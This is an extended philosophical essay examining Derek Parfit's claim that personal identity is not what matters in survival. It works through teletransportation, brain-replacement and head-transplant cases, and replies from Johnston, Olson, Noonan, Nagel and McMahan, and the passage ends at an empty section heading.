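Parfit could answer that the statue's existence consists in the bronze existing and having a certain shape, which a sculptor gave it. These facts can matter a great deal. On his view, though, the additional fact that bronze with this shape and history counts as a statue can't matter. His example of the copse makes this easier to see. Suppose a woman values the trees on the hill behind her house because they keep off the wind. If someone tells her that trees growing together like this are a copse, she has no new reason to protect them.

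In *On Parfit's View That We Are Not Human Beings*, the philosopher Eric Olson describes a problem for the constitutive view. A human organism has a working brain, so it seems able to think. If a person is distinct from the organism, two thinkers seem to be having each of the person's thoughts, and neither could tell whether it was the person or the organism. Parfit later claimed that each of us is the thinking part of a human being, partly to try to solve this problem. The problem does not refute the Argument from Below, which an Identifying Reductionist could also accept.

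### A head on a twin's body

Parfit imagines that a spinal injury has left him partly paralysed, and that his identical twin is dying of a brain disease. When the twin's brain stops working, surgeons could graft Parfit's head onto the rest of the twin's body. Parfit's brain would then control a body just like his own, except that it would not be paralysed.

Some people accept what Parfit called the Bodily Criterion, on which a person continues to exist if and only if their body does. On this view, the operation would kill Parfit, and the person who woke up would be his brother, who would wrongly believe that he was Parfit. Other people might refuse the operation because they were unsure who would wake up, or because they thought it indeterminate. Parfit thought he should accept the operation in any case. The person who woke up would have his brain, memories and character, and would live the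 life Parfit would have lived if cured of his paralysis.

He defended this verdict by considering the same surgery under two assumptions. If we were sure that the patient would survive, we would regard a new torso and limbs much as we regard a new kidney, and we would not mind that someone else's heart would pump his blood. Now suppose we are sure that he will not survive. The surgery is the same, and on the Bodily Criterion his ceasing to exist just consists in the replacement of his body below the neck. Since we have already agreed that this replacement does not matter much in itself, Parfit concluded that the patient's ceasing to exist does not matter much either. He allowed that it might not be irrational to regret it a little, but thought that the cure for the paralysis would far outweigh this.

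Parfit compared two questions about pain to answer the natural objection that "Will that person be me?" is a question about what will happen, not about words. A patient who asks whether a treatment will hurt doesn't know what he will feel. A traveller who is always seasick on the Channel knows exactly what he will feel, and if he wonders whether seasickness counts as pain, he is only asking about the word. Parfit thought that someone who knows what the surgeons will do with his head, and still asks whether he will wake up, also knows what will happen and is only asking about words.

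Many readers would accept the operation for the simpler reason that the person with Parfit's head would be Parfit. Parfit agreed that this is the best description, and he admitted that his claim is harder to test when identity and the other facts go together. The case still counts against people who accept the Bodily Criterion, but he needed a different operation for those who think identity follows the brain.

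### Can the order of surgery matter?

Suppose every cell in a patient's brain has a defect that will eventually kill him. Surgeons can replace all the cells with replicas without the defect in two ways. With the *alternating* method, they perform a hundred operations, and in each one they remove a hundredth of the brain and insert a replica of that part. With the *removal-first* method, they remove the whole brain, part by part, before they insert any replicas. Either way, the patient's skull ends up containing the same new cells in the same arrangement, and the person who wakes up has his memories and character.

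A ship can survive the gradual replacement of all its planks, and so, it seems, can a brain. With the alternating method, the patient's brain continues to exist. With the removal-first method, it ceases to exist, and his body receives a new one. What happens to the patient depends on the criterion of identity:

| What identity requires | Alternating | Removal-first |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity caused by enough of the same brain | He survives | He dies |
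| The same, but with no answer if only one of the two is present (Parfit, 2012) | He survives | No answer |
| Psychological continuity with any reliable cause | He survives | He survives |

In 1995 Parfit assumed a criterion that requires enough of the same brain. On that criterion, the difference between life and death consists in whether the surgeons alternate between removing and inserting brain parts or remove them all before inserting any. Parfit thought the order could not matter in itself. If it doesn't, and there is nothing more to the patient's ceasing to exist, then his ceasing to exist does not matter. Parfit's 2012 version makes the contrast less stark, but the order of surgery would still settle whether the patient definitely survives.

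This case is more telling than the Physical Spectrum, because the surgeons replace all of the patient's brain cells both times, so nobody can object that one method keeps more of him. But Parfit may have understated the difference between the methods. With the removal-first method, the patient's skull is empty for a time. With the alternating method, he could go home to his family between operations, and someone might reasonably think that this matters in itself. Parfit could reply by supposing that the surgeons perform all hundred operations in one afternoon, under a single anaesthetic, so that the patient is unconscious throughout whichever method they use. It is then hard to see what he gains from alternation, except that it would be correct to say that he survived. Someone could still insist that the brain's continuity matters in itself, but if the Argument from Below is sound, they cannot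 support this by saying that survival matters.

### Johnston's Argument from Above

Johnston thinks someone can support it in exactly that way. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, quotes Johnston's claim that the brain's role in sustaining Relation R, "although not significant in itself, is of great derivative significance". Survival matters and requires the same brain, so keeping the same brain matters. Johnston called this arguing from above. The argument gives the patient a strong reason to insist on the alternating method, even if the order of surgery does not matter in itself.

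Parfit compared the two directions of argument in cases where nobody's identity is in doubt. Suppose brain damage leaves someone irreversibly unconscious, but their heart keeps beating. They are still alive, but this just consists in the functioning of their heart and other organs. If that functioning is not good for them or anyone else, Parfit argued, then it doesn't matter that they are still alive. Someone arguing from above would say that it is good to be alive, so we should hope that our hearts would keep beating in this condition for as long as possible. Some people instead ask in their living wills for doctors to stop their hearts. An opponent could argue from above that stopping a living person's heart is killing, and killing is always wrong except in self-defence. Parfit thought that people who reason like this give too much weight to whether the word "kill" applies.

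Parfit's other example concerns free will. Suppose we became convinced that a choice is free if and only if nobody has discovered its causes. It seems absurd that whether someone deserves prison could depend on how much scientists have discovered. So we should conclude either that unfree choices can deserve punishment or that free choices can't. Someone arguing from above would say that the discovery matters after all, because it makes the choice unfree. Parfit's conclusion is more plausible, but the example favours him, since few people would accept that definition of freedom for long.

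Kowalczyk describes a case that seems to favour Johnston. Suppose scientists discover that pain is the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres. Our bodies also contain A-delta fibres, which are similar but slightly thicker because they have an insulating sheath. The sheath doesn't seem to matter in itself, but if it made the difference between pain and no pain, we would conclude that it did matter. Kowalczyk's general objection is that Parfit's argument works just as well in reverse. Parfit starts from the claim that the facts survival consists in don't matter, and infers that survival doesn't either. Someone else can start from the belief that survival matters and infer that those facts matter too, so Parfit needs to justify his starting point. *Survival by Redescription* applies the same objection to death, arguing that death could be bad even if Relation R matters and holds to some degree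 afterwards.

### If everything is particles, does nothing matter?

Johnston also argued that Parfit's principle, combined with physicalism, implies that nothing matters. If physicalism is true, all facts consist in facts about fundamental particles. The position of a particle has no rational or moral importance in itself. By premise 2, nothing else would have any importance either, including pain, friendship and Relation R. Johnston took this as a reason to reject Parfit's principle as absurd, not as a proof of nihilism.

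Parfit answered that he had meant a closer relation, which is partly conceptual. Someone who knew all the facts about a person's physical and psychological continuities, and understood the concept of a person, could work out any remaining facts about identity. But even if we knew how every particle in a woman's body was moving, and understood all our concepts, we could not work out everything relevant about her. Parfit therefore applied his principle only where the higher-level fact is *merely conceptual* in relation to the lower-level facts. He called this view "realism about importance" because he thought that what matters is reality, not how we describe it.

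This restriction seems principled. It limits the principle to cases where we know all the facts that make a word apply. The claim that it is then irrational to care whether the word applies is much more plausible than the idea that importance must always lie at the lowest level, which was always doubtful. The restriction also gives Parfit an answer about the nerve fibres. He never thought that whether a creature is in pain was a merely verbal question. The discovery about C-fibres would show us which nerves produce something we already had reason to care about.

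The restricted principle also applies to Parfit's own account of what matters. Continuity requires strong connectedness, which Parfit defines as at least half the usual number of direct connections from one day to the next. If the usual number is 1,000, a person with 500 connections to yesterday is strongly connected and a person with 499 isn't. Once we know how many connections each person has, calling one of them strongly connected tells us nothing more about either mind. So by Parfit's own principle the threshold can't matter, and continuity can matter only as far as the connections and their overlap do.

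Whether the principle applies to personal identity is less clear, because it requires facts about identity to be conceptual in Parfit's sense. Kowalczyk denies that this follows from reductionism. Facts about persons may depend wholly on facts about minds and bodies without rules of language connecting the two. What the word "person" applies to depends on us, since we could have used it for cabbages, but it doesn't follow that whether someone is a person or will exist tomorrow depends on us. Kowalczyk thinks that, outside law and literature, words can't create new things. This view leaves room for what Johnston called ordinary further facts, which are facts about persons that involve neither souls nor linguistic fictions.

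Johnston told The Orb that he had considered it very difficult, both theoretically and empirically, to determine what our essence is, if we have one. He added that we apply our terms using rough criteria that work in ordinary cases, like the generalization that birds can fly, rather than by grasping necessary and sufficient conditions. If so, someone could fully understand the concept of a person and still be unable to work out whether the patient survives the removal-first method. Parfit would conclude from this that the question is empty, while Johnston would say that we might have more to find out.

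Parfit agreed that there can be more to find out in some cases. Suppose we watch a strange process happen to an unknown animal, and ask whether the result is the same animal or its offspring. Even if we saw every detail, the answer could depend on whether the process is part of the natural development of that kind of animal, which biologists might not yet know. If persons are animals, some questions about our own identity could be open in the same way. But Parfit pointed out that his cases all involve artificial intervention, and nothing about how human beings naturally develop would tell us whether a human being survives when a surgeon replaces their entire brain. This is a good answer about biology, but it doesn't address the suggestion that there are truths about which things exist, and how long they last, that neither biology nor our use of words settles.

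### How many things are in the hospital bed?

Olson argues in *Parfit's Metaphysics and What Matters in Survival* (2019) that Parfit's striking claims don't follow from reductionism, but depend mostly on an unstated "capacious ontology" of material things. Noonan explains in *The Fission Argument for the Unimportance of Identity Cannot Be Correct* (2024) that, on this view, every matter-filled region of space and time contains a material thing with exactly the same boundaries. So besides your kitchen table, there is a thing consisting of its left half from noon until midnight.

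The removal-first method shows how the generous view would help Parfit. On that view, many things made of the same matter lie in the patient's bed before the surgery. One of them will end when the surgeons take out the last of the old brain, and another will last until the person with the new brain goes home. If we know all this, the only remaining question is which of them "the patient" refers to, and that is a question about language. But if there is only one candidate in the bed, whether it will still exist after the surgery is a question about that thing, and how we use words doesn't settle it. Reductionism alone doesn't determine how many things are there. Someone can reject souls, and hold that a person's existence just consists in physical and mental events, without believing in half-tables that last for twelve hours.

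The generous view also weakens Parfit's conclusion. Noonan sets out two claims that Olson distinguishes. The *strong* claim, which Parfit intended, is that identity is never what matters, and only some sort of psychological continuity is. The *weak* claim is that what matters is always that someone survives, though it may be someone else who now coincides with you, sharing all your matter. If the generous view is true, someone who was in the bed before the removal-first surgery is still there afterwards, even if we wouldn't call him the patient. Someone also exists both before and after a division. So neither case preserves everything that matters without anybody surviving, and both are compatible with the weak claim. Olson expects most people to find the weak claim baffling, and doubts that it would change how they think.

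Noonan argues that the argument from division fails even without the generous view. He holds that a person can't cease to exist merely because of what happens to somebody else. When Prince John pardons the Merry Men, the number of outlaws in Sherwood Forest falls from 100 to 0, but nothing happens to the men themselves. Likewise, if someone survives when surgeons transplant one half of his brain and destroy the other, then someone must survive when both transplants succeed. This reasoning doesn't extend to the two ways of replacing a brain, because the surgeons do different things to the patient himself. Against the Argument from Below, Noonan relies on Olson's view that the argument requires the capacious ontology. He concludes that we have no good reason to accept that identity doesn't matter.

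That conclusion seems too strong, because if the generous view is true, survival is so easy that it can't explain much. Kowalczyk describes a typical version on which there is a thing made up of your life until now and a stranger's life from now on. That thing shares all your matter at this moment, and tomorrow it will be wherever the stranger is. Yet you have no special reason to dread the stranger's trip to the dentist. A defender of the weak claim will say that this thing is not a person, so its survival is not the survival of *someone*. But the natural explanation is that the stranger's thoughts are not psychologically continuous with yours. If so, continuity distinguishes the futures you have reason to care about from the others, while something survives in every case. This comes close to the strong claim, but no imaginary case could establish that claim, because on the generous view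 something survives whenever continuity holds.

If Parfit rejects the generous view, he avoids this problem but needs another reason to think that questions about identity are merely verbal. Sidelle argues in *Is There a True Metaphysics of Material Objects?* that the rival accounts of what material things there are, and how they last through change, are equally good ways of describing the world, and that there is no fact of the matter about which is true. This would give Parfit a reason, because whether the patient survives the removal-first surgery would depend on which description we adopt. But the same would hold for every ship, statue and cat, so Parfit would need to defend a much larger claim than that we have no souls.

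## Is being destroyed and replicated about as good as ordinary survival?

When surgeons divide the patient's brain, both halves stay alive. So someone can accept the argument from division and still refuse the teletransporter, because the machine destroys the whole brain. The Argument from Below doesn't settle the matter either, since it leaves open which lower-level facts are important. To defend his claim that being destroyed and replicated would be about as good as ordinary survival, Parfit had to show that psychological relations matter in themselves and that keeping the same brain doesn't.

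### What should an egoist care about?

Parfit asked the question about an egoist, who cares only about his own interests. The rest of us might care what happens to a stranger, which makes it harder to tell what our special concern depends on. Suppose the egoist hears that somebody will be in agony next week. What relation to that person would give him a reason to be afraid? Parfit compared four answers:

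| Relation that justifies the egoist's concern | Does it hold between the traveller and his Replica? |
|---|---|
| Physical continuity | No |
| Relation R with its normal cause | No |
| Relation R with any reliable cause | Yes, if the machine is reliable |
| Relation R with any cause | Yes |

Parfit rejected physical continuity as what matters by asking why the brain should be special. Someone who receives a donor's kidney loses nothing important if the new kidney works as well as the old one. If the brain is different because it carries a person's memories and character, then its survival should matter only while it carries them. It no longer does once Williams's surgeon has destroyed everything distinctive in the prisoner's mind. Parfit thought that an egoist in the prisoner's place would then have no special reason to care about the person who woke up.

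It is more plausible that Relation R matters, but only when the same brain carries it. Parfit's argument against this view runs roughly as follows:

1. Relation R holds between the traveller and the Replica.
2. If the Replica is not the traveller, this just consists in the facts that they are not physically continuous and that R therefore lacks its normal cause.
3. So the traveller should ignore the fact that the Replica is not him, and ask how much those other facts matter.
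4. The abnormal cause can't matter much, because its effect is the same.
5. The loss of this particular brain and body can't matter much, because what we value in ourselves and others is our loves, ambitions, achievements, memories and the like.
6. So the traveller loses very little.

Step 3 applies the Argument from Below, so only those who accept that argument still have to decide about steps 4 and 5.

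### Does it matter how the psychology gets there?

The comparison with artificial eyes supports step 4. It would be silly to tell a blind man to refuse the plastic lenses just because human sight normally works in another way. Parfit allowed that the man might dislike the lenses because they would make him look disturbing to other people. Replication doesn't have this drawback, because the Replica has a normal human brain and body.

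The comparison shows that an unusual cause is not in itself a defect. But it takes for granted that the traveller survives to benefit from the machine, as the blind man survives to benefit from the lenses. Someone who is afraid of the teletransporter may agree that the Replica will have an excellent mind but doubt that the traveller will be there to enjoy it. Parfit would answer that once the traveller knows what will happen to his brain, body and psychology, there is nothing more to know about whether he will be there. That answer depends on reductionism, which the comparison does not support.

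Parfit also thought that the cause need not be reliable. Suppose the machine usually fails, and the person who steps out on Mars is usually nothing like the traveller. It would then be rational to pay for the spaceship. But on a rare successful trip, the traveller would have everything he would have had if the machine always worked. Parfit compared this to a treatment that seldom helps but occasionally cures a patient completely. Those patients are as healthy as they would be if it cured everyone.

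It is less clear whether there must be a cause at all. McMahan's *It Might Have Been!* describes Parfit as holding that two mental states need only be qualitatively similar, without any causal relation between them. Suppose the radio message never reaches Mars, but a faulty Replicator assembling bodies at random happens to produce the traveller's exact double. On this reading, the traveller has what matters. The medical comparison gives this some support, since a patient who recovers by luck is as healthy as one cured by doctors. But Parfit's own definition of quasi-memory requires an apparent memory to depend causally on the experience. The double's apparent memories would be accurate only by coincidence, so a large part of Relation R would be missing. Parfit's claim is easier to defend if "any cause" means that there must be some cause, of whatever kind. The teletransporter meets that condition,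 because the scan of the traveller's brain determines what the Replica seems to remember.

### A wedding ring and a wife

Parfit did give the body some importance. He thought the new body should be similar enough to the old one to allow full psychological connectedness, and that a body of the opposite sex would not be. For a few people, including some who are very beautiful, an exact physical likeness might also matter. But these are reasons to want a certain kind of body, which the machine provides.

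Parfit also allowed that someone might want the person on Mars to have their present brain for sentimental reasons. Many people, similarly, would not exchange their wedding ring for an exact copy, because they want the ring that was part of the ceremony. He thought it would not be irrational to care about this a little, but it would be irrational to care a great deal, or to pay much more to travel by spaceship.

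We can also ask how we should feel if someone we love were replicated. Williams imagined a machine that makes many copies of a woman called Mary Smith. A man who loved her simply as a Mary Smith might settle for whichever copy lived nearby, even a run-down one, as an opera lover will go to a poor provincial performance of *Figaro* rather than none at all. Williams thought that much of what we call loving a person would begin to break down under these conditions. He took this as a warning not to undervalue our actual situation, in which each person we love has one particular body.

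Parfit agreed that a world with many coexisting copies would threaten much of what we value, but he thought this would not be so if replication never produced more than one successor. He imagined falling in love with Mary Smith, who uses a Replicator once a year to stay young. Her identical twin could not take her place, because mutual love involves a shared history, but each Replica would have full quasi-memories of Mary's time with him. Parfit thought that he ought to love the Replica, and that grief for the woman who had pressed the button would be unjustified.

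The example of the twin is good evidence that we don't love people for their particular bodies, since we care about a history that the twin lacks and the Replica seems to remember. It is weaker evidence about grief. A husband could love the Replica as much as he had loved his wife and still grieve because he thought she had died in the machine. Whether he would be making a mistake depends on what his wife had reason to want when she pressed the button.

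### The man who stays on Earth

Parfit's claim is much harder to accept in the Branch-Line Case, where the man on Earth has a few days to live and is talking to his Replica, who will live for forty years on Mars. The Replica is fully continuous with the traveller as he was when he pressed the button, but will not remember anything the dying man has thought or felt since then.

Parfit compared these last days to the effect of a sleeping pill that erases the memory of the half-hour before sleep. Someone who solves a practical problem during that half-hour won't remember the solution in the morning, so he has to write himself a letter as if to another person. Parfit had taken such pills, and once found such a letter under his razor. Few people would regard the end of the half-hour as anything like death.

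Nothing in the pill case corresponds to the conversation between Earth and Mars, so Parfit added the Physics Exam. In it, he does two calculations in separate streams of consciousness and would have to pass himself a note to communicate between them. If it helps, the dying man can think of himself as also having two streams, one on Earth and one on Mars.

The cases still differ, because after the exam the two streams join and Parfit remembers both, while the dying man's stream stops. To bring the cases closer, we can combine them. Suppose that a drug affects only one half of the student's brain, so that when his mind reunites he will remember only one of the calculations. Most people would probably say that, in the stream he will forget, he has no reason to dread the end of the exam. But they might say so because both halves of his brain will keep working. Someone who thinks that the brain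 matters can therefore accept what Parfit said about the pill and the exam, and still think that the man on Earth is facing death.

If we set the brain aside, the overlap seems to take away little. The dying man loses a few days' memories and any decisions he has not passed on. On Parfit's view, the worst thing about the New Scanner is that somebody has to live through those days in fear and then have a heart attack. If the machine had destroyed his body at once, nobody would have lived through them, and the case would have been Simple Teletransportation. Many people will find it hard to believe that an earlier death could make the story so much less bad. Parfit could reply that the New Scanner case seems worse to us because we picture a frightened man.

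Parfit conceded that a long overlap between a person's life and his Replica's would make a difference. If an old man is dying, and his Replica has lived a separate life for forty years, the old man's prospect is better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival. An overlap of ten days or ten minutes should make little difference. Gustafsson finds this somewhat arbitrary. Parfit can answer that he needs no cut-off, because the overlap matters only through its effects. Over forty years, the two men acquire different memories, aims and habits, and the connections between them gradually weaken.

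That answer has an awkward consequence when the New Scanner works properly and both men can expect to live for forty years. On the first day, the relation between them is just what it would have been if one man had a damaged heart. So if the man with the damaged heart has almost everything that matters in the Replica's future, the healthy man does too. Likewise, soon after the division, Lefty and Righty should each regard the other's future almost as his own. Gustafsson takes Parfit to deny this where both will live for a long time. But Parfit held that what matters depends on the relation between two people, and it is hard to see how one man's life expectancy could change that relation. Parfit would be more consistent if he accepted the odd result and added that this mutual concern should fade as the two lives diverge.

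Parfit admitted that this is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe. The dying man must direct his concern back to the moment before the scan, and then forward along the Replica's life. Parfit thought this would naturally be difficult, so he did not consider the difficulty a sufficient objection. But he also denied that psychological continuity is transitive when a chain runs back in time and then forward, so strictly speaking the dying man is not continuous with the Replica's future. Parfit can say at most that the dying man's relation to the Replica is very close to the one that matters.

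### Nagel's brain and Phoenix Parfit

Thomas Nagel suggested that each of us is essentially whatever causes our psychological continuity, which is in fact the brain. He imagined that someone would destroy his brain during the night and produce a Replica, and wrote, "Trying to summon my courage, I prepare for the end."

Nagel supported his view by claiming that we use "I" to refer to whatever explains our psychological continuity, even if we don't know what that is. Parfit agreed that the brain explains this continuity, but denied that "I" refers to it. The name "France" does not refer to the French government, since France could survive a period of anarchy. Similarly, "I" can refer to a person without referring to the brain on which that person's existence depends. Parfit thought his answers showed only that one could defensibly disagree with Nagel, so he offered a second reply, which supposes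 that Nagel is right.

Nagel imagined a community in which everyone over the age of thirty enters a Scanning Replicator once a year. The machine destroys the person's brain and body and makes a Replica that has not aged. Nagel called these people *series-persons*, because each of them can have a series of bodies joined by Relation R. He claimed that using the machine would not be irrational for them. Parfit added that they could have a new blueprint made every day in case of fatal accidents, which would make them potentially immortal.

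Parfit then argued that if Nagel is right about persons, series-persons already exist. Wherever there is a person, there is also a series-person with the same body and thoughts. Teletransportation would kill the person but not the series-person. In a passage typed in November 1982, Parfit announced that the pronouns in the rest of his book would refer to series-persons. He named himself Phoenix Parfit, after the mythical bird that burns to ashes and returns in a new body.

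He thought this would be an improvement, because the concept of a series-person picks out something more important. Nagel had also described *day-persons*, who cease to exist whenever they fall asleep. Parfit considered this a worse concept than that of a person, because interruptions in consciousness don't matter if psychological continuity survives them. He argued that if a person is essentially a brain, the concept of a person is worse than that of a series-person for a similar reason.

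This argument is unlikely to reassure a frightened traveller. If Nagel is right, one of the beings in the cubicle who thinks "I am afraid" is about to cease to exist, and the survival of another being with the same thought gives him little reason for comfort. Parfit ranked the concepts by how well they fit what matters, so he could not use the ranking to show that Relation R is what matters.

But Nagel's concession about the imaginary community creates a problem for his own view. The community's members could have brains, bodies and minds just like ours, and the machine would do the same thing to them as to us. If it is rational for them to enter the machine every year, Nagel has to explain why the same process would be a disaster for us. He can say that they are a different kind of being, with a different criterion of identity, but that seems a slight basis for deciding whether to press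 the button.

### Two ways to read the comparison

The claim that replication is about as good as ordinary survival leaves open how good either is. Suppose we score ordinary survival, as most people imagine it, at 100 and death at 0. Someone who agrees with Parfit could score both replication and ordinary survival at 95, which would make replication nearly as good as we took survival to be. They could also score both at 5, which would make survival little better than we feared replication would be.

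Parfit wrote in 1987 that the claim that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival "can be reversed": ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and replicated. He favoured this bleaker version when judging by what people ordinarily believe about survival. The traveller wants the person on Mars to be him in a specially intimate way, but nobody in the future will ever be him in that way, even if he takes the spaceship or stays at home. Parfit wrote that he would not dread pain that a Replica was going to feel after his death, and that he is no more closely related to the person he will be tomorrow than to that Replica.

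Neither reading gives the traveller a reason to pay much more for the spaceship, but they support different attitudes to the rest of his life. On the hopeful reading, he can keep his ordinary concern for his future and extend it to the Replica. On the bleak reading, he should care less about his own future, and perhaps should have no special concern for it at all, a view Parfit called the Extreme Claim. The arguments about the machine support the claim that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, but they don't settle how good either one is.

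Parfit found it hard to keep believing his view on either reading. Nagel had once claimed that believing reductionism is psychologically impossible, but Parfit agreed with the Buddha that it is possible, though very hard. He could believe the view while reflecting on the arguments, and was most confident about division and the middle of the Combined Spectrum. He was less confident when he imagined standing in the cubicle, and suspected that reviewing the arguments would never wholly remove his doubts. In 1987 he still said that he would find his claims about the Branch-Line Case hard to believe, and that it would be far easier to think that what mattered was that soon nobody alive would be him.

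Parfit's comparison of these doubts to fear at a high window is not quite apt, because someone at the window can check the glass and knows that people who stand there don't usually fall. The traveller can't make a similar check by looking at his wife's safe trips, because a Replica of her would say the same things whether or not she had survived. He has only the philosophical arguments, and he may reasonably be less than certain of them. If he thinks there is a one in twenty chance that the machine is as bad as death, he has a good reason to take the spaceship, even though he believes Parfit is probably right.

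### What if consciousness needs the same brain?

Someone can agree with Parfit that identity is not what matters and still refuse to enter the machine. McMahan treats the argument from division as decisive, and agrees that memories, character, beliefs and intentions help to justify a person's concern for the future. But McMahan thinks these connections must depend on the physical continuity of the areas of the brain that produce consciousness. McMahan has called the related account of what we are the Embodied Mind View. The machine on Mars builds the Replica's brain from new matter, so on McMahan's view the traveller has no egoistic reason to care about the Replica.

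One of McMahan's examples suggests why the brain might matter even without Relation R. Over forty hours, someone will gradually reconfigure all the cells in a woman's brain, replacing her memories, beliefs, values and character. She will remain conscious throughout. Immediately afterwards, someone will torture her body. It seems rational for her to fear the torture, although no psychological connections will link her to the person who suffers it. McMahan concludes that continuity of consciousness can by itself justify some concern.

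If that is right, Parfit's comparison between the brain and other organs is incomplete. He assumed the brain is special because it carries memory and character, but it also supports a continuing consciousness. Gustafsson goes further and favours the view that what matters is the continuity of experience, with no gap between one moment of consciousness and the next. He thinks this continuity can hold even through dreamless sleep.

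Parfit could reply that the woman's fear, like the prisoner's, depends on a belief in a further fact. He could also ask what continues during dreamless sleep. If nothing relevant does, an ordinary night seems as bad as the machine. If the brain's capacity for consciousness continues, we can ask why it should matter so much that the old cells have this capacity rather than exact copies of them. This question is harder to avoid when we compare the two ways of replacing a brain, because if McMahan counts only the alternating method as physical continuity, the patient's reasons for concern will depend greatly on the order in which the surgeons work.

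These are serious difficulties, but they don't refute McMahan. Every account of what matters has to treat something as important without deriving its importance from something else, and Parfit does this with memory and character. McMahan also suggests that concern about suffering may be less sensitive to psychological connections than other kinds of concern, which seems plausible. The traveller wants someone to finish his book and look after his children, and the Replica can do both. But his fear of future pain isn't a project someone else can take over, so it is a better test of whether replication preserves everything he cares about.

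*On Parfit's View That We Are Not Human Beings* reports a narrower requirement from Peter Unger, that a person continues to exist only if something physical continuously realizes the person's basic mental capacities. Olson explains why copying someone's mental states into another brain fails this test. The machinery holds information about the original person's mind, but it does not have that person's mental capacities. The process destroys those capacities and then creates new ones just like them. The teletransporter does the same. This is a good reason to say that the Replica is someone else, but Parfit was willing to say that too. It becomes an objection to his claim about what matters only if we add that identity is what matters, or that continuous realization matters in itself.

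### Did Parfit change his mind?

Some of Parfit's later work gives the brain a larger role, and a reader might infer that he had given up his claim about replication. Setting out separately what he said about identity and about what matters shows that he had not:

| Date | Identity | What matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | The Wide Psychological Criterion, on which the Replica in Simple Teletransportation is the traveller | Relation R, with any cause |
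| Corrections of 1985 and 1987 | No choice between the criteria | Relation R, with any cause |
| 1995 | A criterion that requires enough of the same brain | A future person who is psychologically continuous with me "and/or" has enough of my brain |
| 1999 | No longer a purely psychological criterion | Continuity and connectedness, with any cause, can have some of the importance that people give to identity |
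| 2012 | Psychological continuity caused by enough of the same brain, with no answer in some cases | Replication would still preserve what matters |

Parfit explained in 1985 that he had withdrawn his support for the Wide Psychological Criterion because it conflicted with his view that we should not try to decide between the criteria. In the corrected book, he still concludes that Relation R matters with any cause. In the 1999 essay, he rejects a purely psychological criterion of identity but keeps the phrase "with any cause" in his claim about what matters. Gustafsson quotes Parfit as saying in 2008 that, for what matters, "it is irrelevant how such continuity is caused".

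Parfit's 1995 wording comes closest to a change, since it mentions the brain in describing what matters. But "and/or" doesn't make the brain necessary, and the Replica meets the condition by being psychologically continuous with the traveller. If anything, the phrase allows the brain to matter in a second way, which Parfit had denied in 1984. Elsewhere in the essay, he presented the view that experiences belong to one person because they depend on the same embodied brain as one possible form of reductionism about identity. He did not say there that this dependence was a condition of what matters.

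The 2012 criterion has problems of its own. *On Parfit's View That We Are Not Human Beings* considers a machine that copies a man's mental states into another brain without changing his own. He still has the same brain, but he is no longer *uniquely* psychologically continuous with his earlier self. The criterion therefore implies that there is no answer to whether he has survived, although the procedure has done him no more harm than an MRI scan. It would imply the same about the man on Earth in the Branch-Line Case if his heart were healthy. Parfit also said in 2012 that a Replica would not be him. But a single Replica would be uniquely psychologically continuous with him and lack his brain, so by his own criterion there should be no answer in that case either.

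Parfit thought that it would not matter if his Replica were not him, and complained that he could not persuade some people of this. He even said he had a reason to wish that animalism, the view that we are human animals, were true. Like the Bodily Criterion, animalism implies that the person who woke up with your head on someone else's body would not be you. Parfit thought that if animalism were true, it would be easier to see that the fact that this person would not be you has no practical or moral importance.

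McMahan, who disagrees with Parfit about the brain, also says that Parfit's view of identity changed but his view of what matters did not. The only hint of a retreat is in the 1999 essay, where Parfit gave psychological continuity and connectedness only "some" of the importance that people attach to identity. This is compatible with his original claim that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, because ordinary survival may have lost just as much importance. He had already allowed in 1984 that a reductionist might think Relation R matters much less than identity would if there were a further fact.

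## How much reason does Relation R give a person to care about their future?

Even if the traveller accepts that the machine would give him about as much as an ordinary night's sleep does, he can still ask how much that is. Parfit thought a reductionist could defend either of two answers. The **Extreme Claim** is that, if reductionism is true, we have no reason to be specially concerned about our own futures. The **Moderate Claim** is that Relation R gives us such a reason.

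The Extreme Claim doesn't imply that we should be indifferent to future pain. The reductionist philosopher John Perry thought he had some reason to prevent a complete stranger's pain. He thought he had only this same reason to prevent his own future pain, unless that pain would interfere with his present projects.

### Why Parfit could not refute either claim

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, raised the worry behind the Extreme Claim when he considered Hume's view that the self is only a series of feelings. He asked why one part of the series should be more concerned with another part of the same series than with any other series. Swinburne, who believes in souls, says that physical and psychological continuity have no value in themselves. He concludes that if identity were nothing more than these, we ought to be indifferent to whether we live or die.

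Parfit once replied that the continuities must matter, because without memory and intention we could not act, plan or even think. He later called this a bad reply. Swinburne can agree that continuity is very important to someone who also has a soul, but deny that it has any value on its own. Parfit also compared the further fact to the sun, and the continuities to a moon that looks pale by day but dominates the sky once the sun has set. A believer in the Extreme Claim can answer that, just as even the brightest moon doesn't turn night into day, the continuities can't replace the further fact.

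The case of division shows why someone might think that Relation R gives no reason for special concern about the future. Suppose that souls exist, and that a man who is about to divide knows his soul will go with Righty. Lefty will have his memories and character, but the man will not feel Lefty's pain. He might even hope that Lefty dies soon, since Lefty will tell the woman he loves that he is the man she knew. So he could reasonably think that psychological continuity alone gives him no reason for special concern. Parfit thought that if the man then stops believing in souls, he can defensibly keep this opinion and conclude that he has no special reason to care about anyone's future, including his own. He could also defensibly change his mind and decide that Relation R is enough to give him such a reason.

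A supporter of the Moderate Claim might argue that we have reasons to care specially about our children and friends, though we are not identical with them. If those relationships can justify special concern, so can Relation R. Parfit rejected this argument too. The extremist can ask why, without a further fact, a mother should care now about what will happen to her child later. Concern for someone else also feels different from concern for oneself. A mother may be more distressed by her child's coming operation than she would be by her own, but she does not expect to feel the child's pain. Perhaps only a further fact could make it reasonable to expect to feel a future pain.

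I think the extremist's question about the mother makes the Extreme Claim harder to accept. The claim was originally about self-concern, but it now also casts doubt on her reasons to care specially about what happens to her child next week. Most of us are more confident that she has such reasons than we are in any theory about what could justify them. This makes it clearer what we might have to give up to accept the Extreme Claim, though it doesn't refute the extremist.

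Chappell offers the moderate a better reply. If the further fact is impossible, it is strange to make it a condition of reasonable anticipation, because nothing could ever have met that condition. Chappell also points out that if our future selves were entirely new people, shooting someone would only prevent a similar person from coming into existence a moment later. Parfit could not easily use the argument from impossibility, because he thought there could have been evidence for a further fact. An extremist can also say that anticipation has always been a mistake, even if we cannot avoid it.

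### A pain next year or a larger pain in forty years

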